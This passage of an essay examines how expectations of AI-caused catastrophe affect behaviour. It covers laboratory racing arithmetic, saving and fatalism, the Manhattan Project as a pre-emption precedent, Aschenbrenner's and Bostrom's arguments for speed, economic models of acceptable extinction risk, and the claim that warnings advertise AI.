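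| Risk from each company | Total with four | Total with five | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |

The added risk peaks when x is 20%. A founder who raises his estimate of x from 20% to 50% therefore has less reason to hold back, although he now thinks the world is in much greater danger. If he comes to share Yudkowsky's near certainty, he will conclude that a fifth company adds almost no risk.

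Even so, in a world of 8 billion people, 3.1 percentage points amounts to about 250 million expected deaths. The person in Kerwin's model weighs her own pleasure against her own health, whereas a company that reasons this way risks everyone else's lives. A high estimate of the danger makes restraint less useful, but it doesn't make building a good idea.

The most doubtful assumption is that the others will build regardless. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so people may still be able to prevent all the exposures in this calculation, unlike a past infection. If the fifth company's refusal persuades just one rival to stop as well, then at x = 50% the total risk falls from 96.9% to 87.5%, a reduction three times as large as the one from stopping alone. If all five stop, the risk disappears. So a pessimist has little reason to stop alone but a very strong reason to seek an agreement. The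 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took much the same position.

The companies' risks are also unlikely to be independent. They use similar methods, and if those methods always produce safe systems or always produce deadly ones, a fifth company adds no risk, whatever the value of x. But a fifth competitor may also push the other four to cut corners. If its arrival raises every company's risk from 10% to 15%, the total goes from 34.4% to 55.6%, an increase of about 21 points instead of 6.6. Most of that increase comes from the other four companies, so a founder who considers only whether his own system will kill everybody will overlook it.

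### Saving for a future that may not arrive

People who expect the end soon may also lose interest in anything that pays off slowly. If the world has a 10% chance of ending each year, it has a 35% chance of lasting another ten years. A benefit ten years away is then worth 35% of what it would be worth in a safe world, and a benefit thirty years away is worth 4%. Milder fears have much less effect. Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by only a tenth.

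Economists first looked for this effect during the Cold War. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of the perceived nuclear threat to a standard statistical model of American saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 to study individuals. It found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for demographic, economic and psychological differences, and that this was consistent with evidence on saving over time and across countries. The fear was common enough to affect a whole economy. At the end of 1983, shortly after ABC broadcast *The Day After*, Gallup found that 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the figure was 29%.

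The surveys can't rule out that some other trait makes people both fearful and bad at saving. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish consider the nuclear studies severely limited as evidence about extinction. A nuclear war could leave survivors, and people who expect to live through a disaster have a reason to save more.

They think studies of individual mortality are more informative. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is better evidence that expecting a short life changes behaviour, because the researchers could compare people who got the news at different times. It may even understate the effect of expecting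 extinction, since a dying parent can still leave money to her children.

Chow and his co-authors argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that if enough people stopped saving because they expected AI to cause a catastrophe, lenders would have less money to lend and interest rates would rise. They point out that rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them rich, because they would have no need to save. According to Schrager's *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), Elon Musk thinks AI will create such abundance that in a decade or two nobody will need to save for retirement. High interest rates therefore can't show whether savers expect catastrophe or abundance. Competition for wealth might also raise rates. In the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because households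 with more wealth when AI arrives will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers.

In practice, AI news seems to have pushed interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mostly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

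In the simplest economic model, lower yields could mean investors had come to see extinction or limitless wealth as less likely, which would be a strange reaction to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. For example, the gains from AI may go to wealthy households, which save much of their income and so increase the demand for safe bonds. They can't tell which explanation is right, but none involves investors giving up on saving because they expect to die.

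Some people who expect catastrophe have given up on saving for retirement. Soares, who puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%, has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. After Google announced its Gemini 1.5 model, one person in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *no one in my org puts money in their pension* regretted every contribution they had made. The news had changed their central forecast less than it had reduced the chance they gave to powerful AI arriving much later. That chance is a sensible thing to focus on, since a pension is most useful if powerful AI arrives late.

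Other people with equally dark expectations keep saving. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises a Business Insider report on six AI safety experts, including Soares. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who gives a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course, still saves because he might survive. If the danger is the same every year, his estimate still leaves about a one in four chance of getting through the next twenty years. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI and puts the risk at 15%, saves more than he used to because AI may take his job.

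Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who founded the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 70% but still plans for retirement, partly for peace of mind. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that people benefit today from knowing they are ready for a normal future. Because that benefit is immediate, having little time left would not reduce it.

Soares's empty retirement account is poor evidence of fatalism in any case, because he spends his working life trying to prevent the catastrophe. The two decisions are consistent. Retirement savings are useful only if the world survives, so the risk of extinction makes them less valuable. Reducing that risk, however, does more good when the risk is greater. Halving a yearly risk of 10% raises the chance of surviving ten years from 35% to 60%, while halving a yearly risk of 1% raises it only from 90%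 to 95%.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If people face that risk within the next two decades, he argues, spending 5% of national output each year to reduce it could be justified. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Spending on AI risk is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk.

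Expecting catastrophe soon does weaken the case for slow precautions. If the yearly risk is 10%, a research programme that needs twenty years has a 12% chance of finishing before the catastrophe. Such an expectation also weakens the case for precautions against other, later dangers. Kerwin cites Emily Oster's work on how people respond less to HIV when other diseases are more likely to kill them. Similarly, someone who expects AI to end the world by 2035 has less reason to worry about the climate in 2080. Some scholars have made a comparable argument that belief in a religious end time weakens support for climate policy.

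### Fear with nothing to do about it

Many people give up without doing any calculation. In 1992 Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening health messages sometimes fail. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they then judge their efficacy, meaning whether some protective action works and whether they can take it.

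A frightened person who believes a remedy will work tries to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine. One who sees no workable remedy tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the people warning her are manipulating her. This makes her feel better but doesn't reduce the danger. This model implies that a more alarming message can backfire if it doesn't also offer a credible response. Experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people think or do, support this only in part.

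Kerwin's fatalist acknowledges the danger and concludes that being careful is pointless. Witte's frightened person may instead tell a pollster that the danger is all hype. A survey would then count her as a sceptic, which makes Witte's model hard to test outside a laboratory.

Both accounts fit some of what happened in Malawi. Kaler and Watkins found that people in rural communities there were reluctant to take an HIV test because they assumed it would be positive and that decline and death would follow. Avoiding the test delayed the bad news but didn't protect anyone. Kaler and Watkins connect this fear to exaggerated beliefs about how easily the virus spreads.

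In Kerwin's experiment, learning the true risk made the most pessimistic people 25 percentage points more likely to say they had since taken a test. The size of the effect is uncertain, because people in the district report far more tests than official records contain. The result also doesn't show which account is correct. Learning that the risk was lower than they had thought made infection less frightening, but it also made a negative result seem possible, which gave people a practical reason to get tested.

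Someone who fears HIV can use a condom, but an ordinary citizen has no comparable protection against superintelligence. She can write to her representative or join a protest, but these work only if many others do the same and governments respond. By Witte's account, an enormous threat and so little individual power to reduce it are a bad combination.

According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that warnings about AI are already convincing people that disaster is inevitable, so that they become depressed and give up instead of looking for solutions. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said he sometimes heard from people who were so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped all long-term planning. Both researchers were responding to messages from an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.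 One member of the group described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating.

The distress in these messages seems real, but it is weak evidence of fatalism. The people who wrote them had joined a campaign, and LeCun himself complains that some frightened people demand regulation or a halt to progress. People who make such demands have not given up. If the warnings are pushing people into politics, they are having the effect the campaigners want. Nobody quoted in the article had counted how many people became active and how many withdrew.

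The belief that action can help helps explain why two people with similar estimates of the danger can behave differently. Soares says he does not think extinction is inevitable. In discussing how to live with the threat, he drew on a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis, who hoped people would be playing tennis, not cowering, when the atomic bomb came. Soares would rather they were "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties".

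Soares can be wrong about which actions work. When Coxon contacted him a day or two before resigning from Anthropic, Soares advised him to think about organising his colleagues instead. Coxon resigned anyway and published his warning, which brought Soares's arguments to a much larger audience. Soares now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored him.

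## The view that expecting catastrophe makes people build faster

Fear of a technology can also be a reason to build it. Advocates of pre-emption argue that if a dangerous invention is coming anyway, the worst outcome is for the wrong government or company to have it first. The atomic bomb is the best-known technology built for this reason.

Another argument for building faster starts from the dangers people already face. Disease and old age will kill nearly everyone now alive, and a war or a pandemic may kill many of them sooner. If a technology could prevent most of those deaths, going without it might be more dangerous than building it, even though it could itself cause a catastrophe.

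### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, first responded to the prospect of an atomic bomb with caution. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published theirs. In the summer of 1939 Szilard went to see Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Alexander Sachs, the economist who delivered the letter in October, recalled Roosevelt saying that its purpose was to see "that the Nazis don't blow us up".

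The U.S. government began by giving researchers $6,000. It became serious about building a bomb in 1941, after British scientists reported that one was feasible. By 1944 the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and it eventually cost about $2 billion.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, had also thought of a bomb in 1939. The Independent quotes him as saying that he at first put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". Witte describes this kind of avoidance in frightened people who see no remedy. But Rotblat then came to see a remedy. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a passage in which he recalls convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that his own side would use it.

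Germany, meanwhile, had largely given up on building a bomb. In 1942 the German army handed its uranium research back to civilian institutes, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, gave the physicists only modest funds. The physicists believed they were ahead of everyone else, so fear of an American bomb did not make them hurry. In late 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. He recalled remarking to an American officer that the United States would now not need to use its own, and the officer answering that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

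Rotblat asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Even he had stayed for some time after he began to doubt that the Germans could succeed. He explains in *Joseph Rotblat* that he could not be sure they wouldn't find a shortcut.

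### Why the work continued

Building a weapon to pre-empt a rival makes sense while the chance that the rival gets it first, multiplied by the harm he would do with it, exceeds the harm one's own project may do. By the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, so the original case for the project no longer held. Yet Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered.

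In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave. Most often, they told him they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought they should debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the work should have stopped, but were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said decades later that he could not understand why he had not considered leaving when Germany surrendered, though nobody around him was talking about it.

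The Soviet Union was also a new rival. Rotblat recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this account forty years later and admits he did not remember the exact words.

The people who carried on had reasons to do so. Japan was still fighting, most of the money had been spent, and stopping would not have erased the knowledge of how to make a bomb. But these reasons differed from the one that had persuaded Rotblat to join, and nobody asked the scientists to decide again whether they accepted them.

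In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. They wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. They urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning, and suggested demonstrating it to other countries in an uninhabited place. They argued that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and destroy the trust that countries would need to prevent one. A few days later Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

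Fear probably sped up the development of the atomic bomb. Physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939, so someone was likely to build a bomb eventually, but it is hard to imagine the United States spending $2 billion on untested physics in the middle of a war without the fear of Germany. Germany, which had excellent physicists but no such fear, made no comparable effort. The history also shows that a project started out of fear can continue after the reason for the fear is gone. By the time Germany dropped out, the American project had other purposes and was controlled by people who had never shared Rotblat's conditions.

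### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite this as one sign of how far the argument for racing had spread among politicians and AI executives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on how to control superintelligence, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will be able to dominate everyone else. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when he says the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He reasons that if superintelligent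 AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two might be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He fears that an authoritarian government with such a lead would conquer the world and control its own people completely, and concludes that "the United States must win".

Aschenbrenner also fears the technology itself. He writes that a failure to control superintelligence could be catastrophic and that nobody is on track to prevent such a failure. He sees this as another reason to get ahead, because each side in a close race would abandon caution. A country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment and make its systems safe. It could also set the terms of an agreement to stop the technology from spreading.

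So the plan depends on the leader being willing to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner complains that no laboratory has shown much willingness to make serious sacrifices for safety, and that "we're counting way too much on luck". The Manhattan Project is also discouraging. From late 1944 the United States had about as large a lead as any country could hope for, and the people in charge used it to finish sooner.

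Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out four assumptions behind the case for racing. General AI must be feasible soon, controlling it must allow one country to overpower the rest, a country's security must depend on who gets that power, and a rival must be racing or likely to start. They conclude that even if all four hold, racing would be a mistake, including for the likely winner. It would leave less time to make AI controllable, and it might tempt a country that was falling behind to start a war while it still could. They also dispute the last assumption, because one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to do the same.

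In 1939 Szilard reasonably feared that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb, and he had no way to check. Advocates of an AI race may have less excuse for misjudging a rival, because companies in both the United States and China release many of their models to the public. But outsiders still can't see everything that either country is developing.

Some people call for a race without being afraid of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, who fears a rival rather than the technology, has called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest single risk in an essay opposing safety regulation. Aschenbrenner fears both, so he is a better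 example of someone who wants to build faster because he expects that AI could end in catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner has since made a more general case for speed with the economist Philip Trammell, developing a paper he first wrote in 2020. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of a human-made catastrophe, even if it raises the risk each year for a while. One reason is that a faster society spends less time at each dangerous stage. For example, if a stage carries a 1% risk each year, getting through it in 20 years instead of 40 reduces the total risk from 33% to 18%. The other reason is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may well be high.

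This argument works for dangers that build up over time, such as the danger of nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. It doesn't work for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, because hurrying towards the step doesn't make it safer. The 2024 argument also concerns progress that speeds up in every field at once, including the fields that provide protection, whereas a race to build AI speeds up one technology, perhaps the most dangerous one.

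Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds substantial support for Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but says that the political changes Aschenbrenner called for, including a government takeover of the leading laboratories, have mostly not happened. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that had grown to $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

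### When not building is also deadly

Nick Bostrom, who once did much to spread alarm about superintelligence, has made the strongest case for it as a rescue. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The surgery may kill her at once, but without it she will certainly die before long.

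His simplest calculation covers only people alive today. Suppose they have R years left on average without superintelligence, and would have L years if someone built it and all went well. If building it immediately carries a probability p of killing everyone, their expected remaining life is (1 − p) × L. This is longer than R if p is less than 1 − R/L.

Bostrom takes R to be 40 years. For L he assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the chance of extinction were 99%, expected life would fall to 14 years, so people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should refuse even under these assumptions.

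The high figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk under the same formula would be 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people can also wait for it to become safer.

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. His formula gives these waiting times:

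| Risk if built today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, being more afraid of AI never makes people hurry. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who raises her estimate of it from 20% to 50% should want to wait nine years instead of eight months. People hurry because they fear other dangers, so if the ordinary death rate doubled, the nine-year wait would shrink to about four years. Believing that safety research achieves very little has a similar effect, because it leaves hardly any reason to wait.

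People would also disagree about how long to wait. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) worried that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

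Bostrom advises moving quickly towards general AI and then pausing briefly before putting it into wide use. He argues that a pause would be most valuable then because researchers would learn most about safety in their first months with the actual system. It might also be hardest to arrange then, because the builders would have a finished product and rivals close behind. The United States, for example, bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the Manhattan Project's first test. Bostrom notes that the leading AI company is now only a few months ahead of its rivals.

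The value of a delay depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doing safety research first, and then following the original path up to a year late, reduces that chance to 8%, even if the research is much less productive than he thinks most likely. If he is even roughly right, a short delay could save far more expected life than it loses.

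Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls Bostrom's argument accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and would like to reach 65. Bostrom himself warns, in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he has left out the usual aim of minimising existential risk. He accepts that if medicine could soon slow ageing without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

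### Discounting, risk aversion and future people

In Bostrom's simplest model, a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. Many people value distant years less. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life a century away is worth about a twentieth of one today, and the break-even risk in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it falls from 97% to 44%. At the same discount rate, it rises to 72% if life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

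Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. However, factoring in the degree of risk aversion he takes from studies of health decisions lowers the 97% figure only to about 93%.

Risk aversion matters much more if AI's main benefit is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. If each doubling of income is worth as much to people as the last, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. Economists more often assume stronger risk aversion, under which each doubling is worth less than the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly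 risk is 2%, they should not start under either assumption.

Jones also considers a one-time gamble on AI instead of a yearly one. With the stronger risk aversion, he finds that even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%, because a person can enjoy only so much money. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 30%. Longer life is the one benefit that doesn't lose its value this way, because the gamble puts life at stake. Bostrom's very high figure therefore depends on the hope that superintelligence will cure ageing, and someone who expects it only to make people rich should accept a much smaller risk.

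In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) leave out longer lives and get an even wider range of acceptable risks. With growth of 30% a year, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% if each doubling of income is worth the same, but only 0.28% under the moderately higher risk aversion they consider realistic. They also point out that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for this kind of risk.

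Counting future people usually strengthens the case for waiting. If humanity could last another million years, a century's delay would use up a ten-thousandth of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by just 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in 2003. The argument assumes humanity would be safe while it waited, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny.

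Jones found an exception. When he gave more weight to the future, the acceptable risk fell, as expected, if AI brought only wealth, but rose above 90% if AI also halved the death rate. In his model, future generations would live longer too, so with the same number of births, more people would be alive at any time. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution.

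### Climate fear and solar geoengineering

These models concern what people should do if they fear death from other causes. Surveys about solar geoengineering give some idea of whether fear actually makes people favour a risky remedy. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. It could disrupt rainfall, and stopping it suddenly would make temperatures rise fast.

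In a 2024 study, Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people in 30 countries and found that people in poorer countries were more supportive of technologies that intervene in the climate. The researchers linked this partly to their younger age, and partly to how urgent they thought climate change was and how vulnerable they felt to it. The link was especially strong for solar geoengineering. But people in these countries also worried more that such technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that solar geoengineering would spread risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. They seem to have accepted the technology despite its dangers, as the rescue argument predicts. Under the affect heuristic, people who liked the technology would also think it safer.

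The survey can't show that fear caused the support, since people in rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. It also measured opinions about a technology that few respondents knew much about.

An experiment in Germany suggests that a risky remedy can itself be frightening. Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people a chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions, after telling some of them about sulphate spraying. Those who had heard about the spraying spent more on offsets, apparently because they saw it as a threat. They might have spent less if they had seen it as a rescue.

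## The view that warnings advertise the technology

People who want to stop a technology may speed it up by telling the world how powerful it is. An investor who hears that AI could kill everyone may conclude that it could also do almost anything else, and a general may conclude that he needs to get it before his enemies do.

Critics of AI warnings often combine the argument that warnings advertise the technology with the claim that AI companies don't believe their own warnings and issue them to sell their products. These are separate claims, because a campaigner's sincere warnings could still enrich the companies, and a company's cynical warnings could fail to attract any investors. Knowing whether an executive is sincere therefore doesn't settle whether his warnings make anyone build faster.

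### Whether the companies mean it

In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* (June 2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "doom trolling", by which he means solemnly describing the harm their products will do while acting helpless to prevent it. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they are morally obliged to stop work at once and lobby to make everyone else stop, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He suggests they may want to make their technology look powerful before they sell shares to the public, or to attract engineers from a Silicon Valley culture full of such fears. He also mentions the investor David Sacks, who suspects Anthropic of trying to burden smaller competitors with regulations, a motive like the one Ng suspects.

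In *Dear AI Companies*, published on his website, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The comparison leaves out the AI companies' main excuse. Ford could protect its customers from the trucks by no longer selling them, whereas Anthropic's leaders think that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing and everyone would still be in danger. They may be wrong, but they can sincerely believe this and keep building, so Newport's two explanations are not the only ones.

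Newport replies that in the 1990s the American biotech industry lobbied for limits on human cloning rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. But cloning a person offered companies little profit and governments no military advantage, so they gave up much less by holding back.

Many people inside the companies do seem to believe their own warnings. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* (2026). Writing such a post carries little personal risk, but Coxon gave up his job, and Bostrom and Altman gave similar warnings in 2014 and 2015, before OpenAI existed.

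In a May 2026 podcast episode, *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, Newport himself traced the warnings to sincere beliefs in Silicon Valley communities that had long worried about existential risk. He thought the warnings were bad for business, and that executives were dropping them partly because public share offerings were approaching. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion a month later that executives were using warnings of doom to prepare for those same offerings.

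Critics have a better case against particular announcements. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. Mafinyani (2026), in *Too dangerous to release, too valuable to question*, cites a Financial Times report that the company actually lacked the computing power to serve everyone. He also describes a test in which eight freely available models all detected the flaw that Anthropic had publicised most. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it, and a company that is short of computing power can also be worried about hackers. But The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, and that little happened when it later released the model.

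People who dismissed the Mythos warning disagreed about what was wrong with it. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes LeCun, who called it "BS from self-delusion", and Sacks, who spoke of "scare tactics". LeCun's criticism implies that Anthropic believed its own warning. Philip Ball takes a similar position in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself.

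In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is convenient for tech executives whatever they believe, because it lets them avoid addressing the harms AI already does. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but Coxon's resignation that week explains it equally well. Experimenters have also tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public.

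### The own goal

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI hype, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) that those who wanted to slow AI down had "only accelerated it". He argued that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity, helped to make them rich, and helped to persuade the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus mostly grants that the people issuing warnings have good intentions.

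Marcus draws on an essay by Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reproduces much of the essay. Mock compares Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to a six-year-old who has seen a McDonald's commercial in every break and is then driven past a McDonald's. The commercials stand for years of claims that whoever controls AI controls the future. The socialist magazine Jacobin applies the same reasoning to investors. Its *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also seems to deserve a massive share of society's resources.

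This argument works only if a warning convinces people that AI is powerful, their belief brings the companies money or political support they would not otherwise have had, and that support leads somebody to build the technology sooner.

Ball's article suggests why a warning might convince people of AI's power. Most of the public assumes that its makers know best, and a builder who says his invention frightens him sounds more believable than one who only praises it.

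However, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a government that believed the whole warning would not want superintelligence, because the technology would kill its makers too. Mock replies that people like Hegseth hear about the power and ignore the danger. Most people don't seem to listen that way. In experiments on the affect heuristic, people who learned that a technology was risky came to think it less useful. But warnings might still promote the technology if even a few investors or ministers listen selectively.

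The best testimony that this has happened comes from Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took general AI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky himself regards OpenAI's founding as a disaster. Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduces Altman's post, describes it as Altman firing back at a critic, so he may have exaggerated to annoy Yudkowsky. But Altman knew first-hand why he had helped found OpenAI.

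The story about DeepMind is at least partly true, but it involves an introduction more than a warning. Yudkowsky met the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, at the Singularity Summit conference and introduced them to Peter Thiel, who invested. Millicosm's *Book Review* takes this from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Thiel seems to have had an investor's ordinary motives. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same book, he backed DeepMind in 2010 partly because few other people would, and had stopped by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

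In 2010 the people who feared general AI were among the few who thought anyone could build it, so their conferences were a sensible place to look for money. They quite plausibly influenced the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, but it is less plausible that investors still needed their help once ChatGPT was available to try.

### Following the money

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages investment in AI and fuels a race between nations. In a philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) agree that investment and warnings grew together. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused this increase, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed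 investors and the resulting boom alarmed other people.

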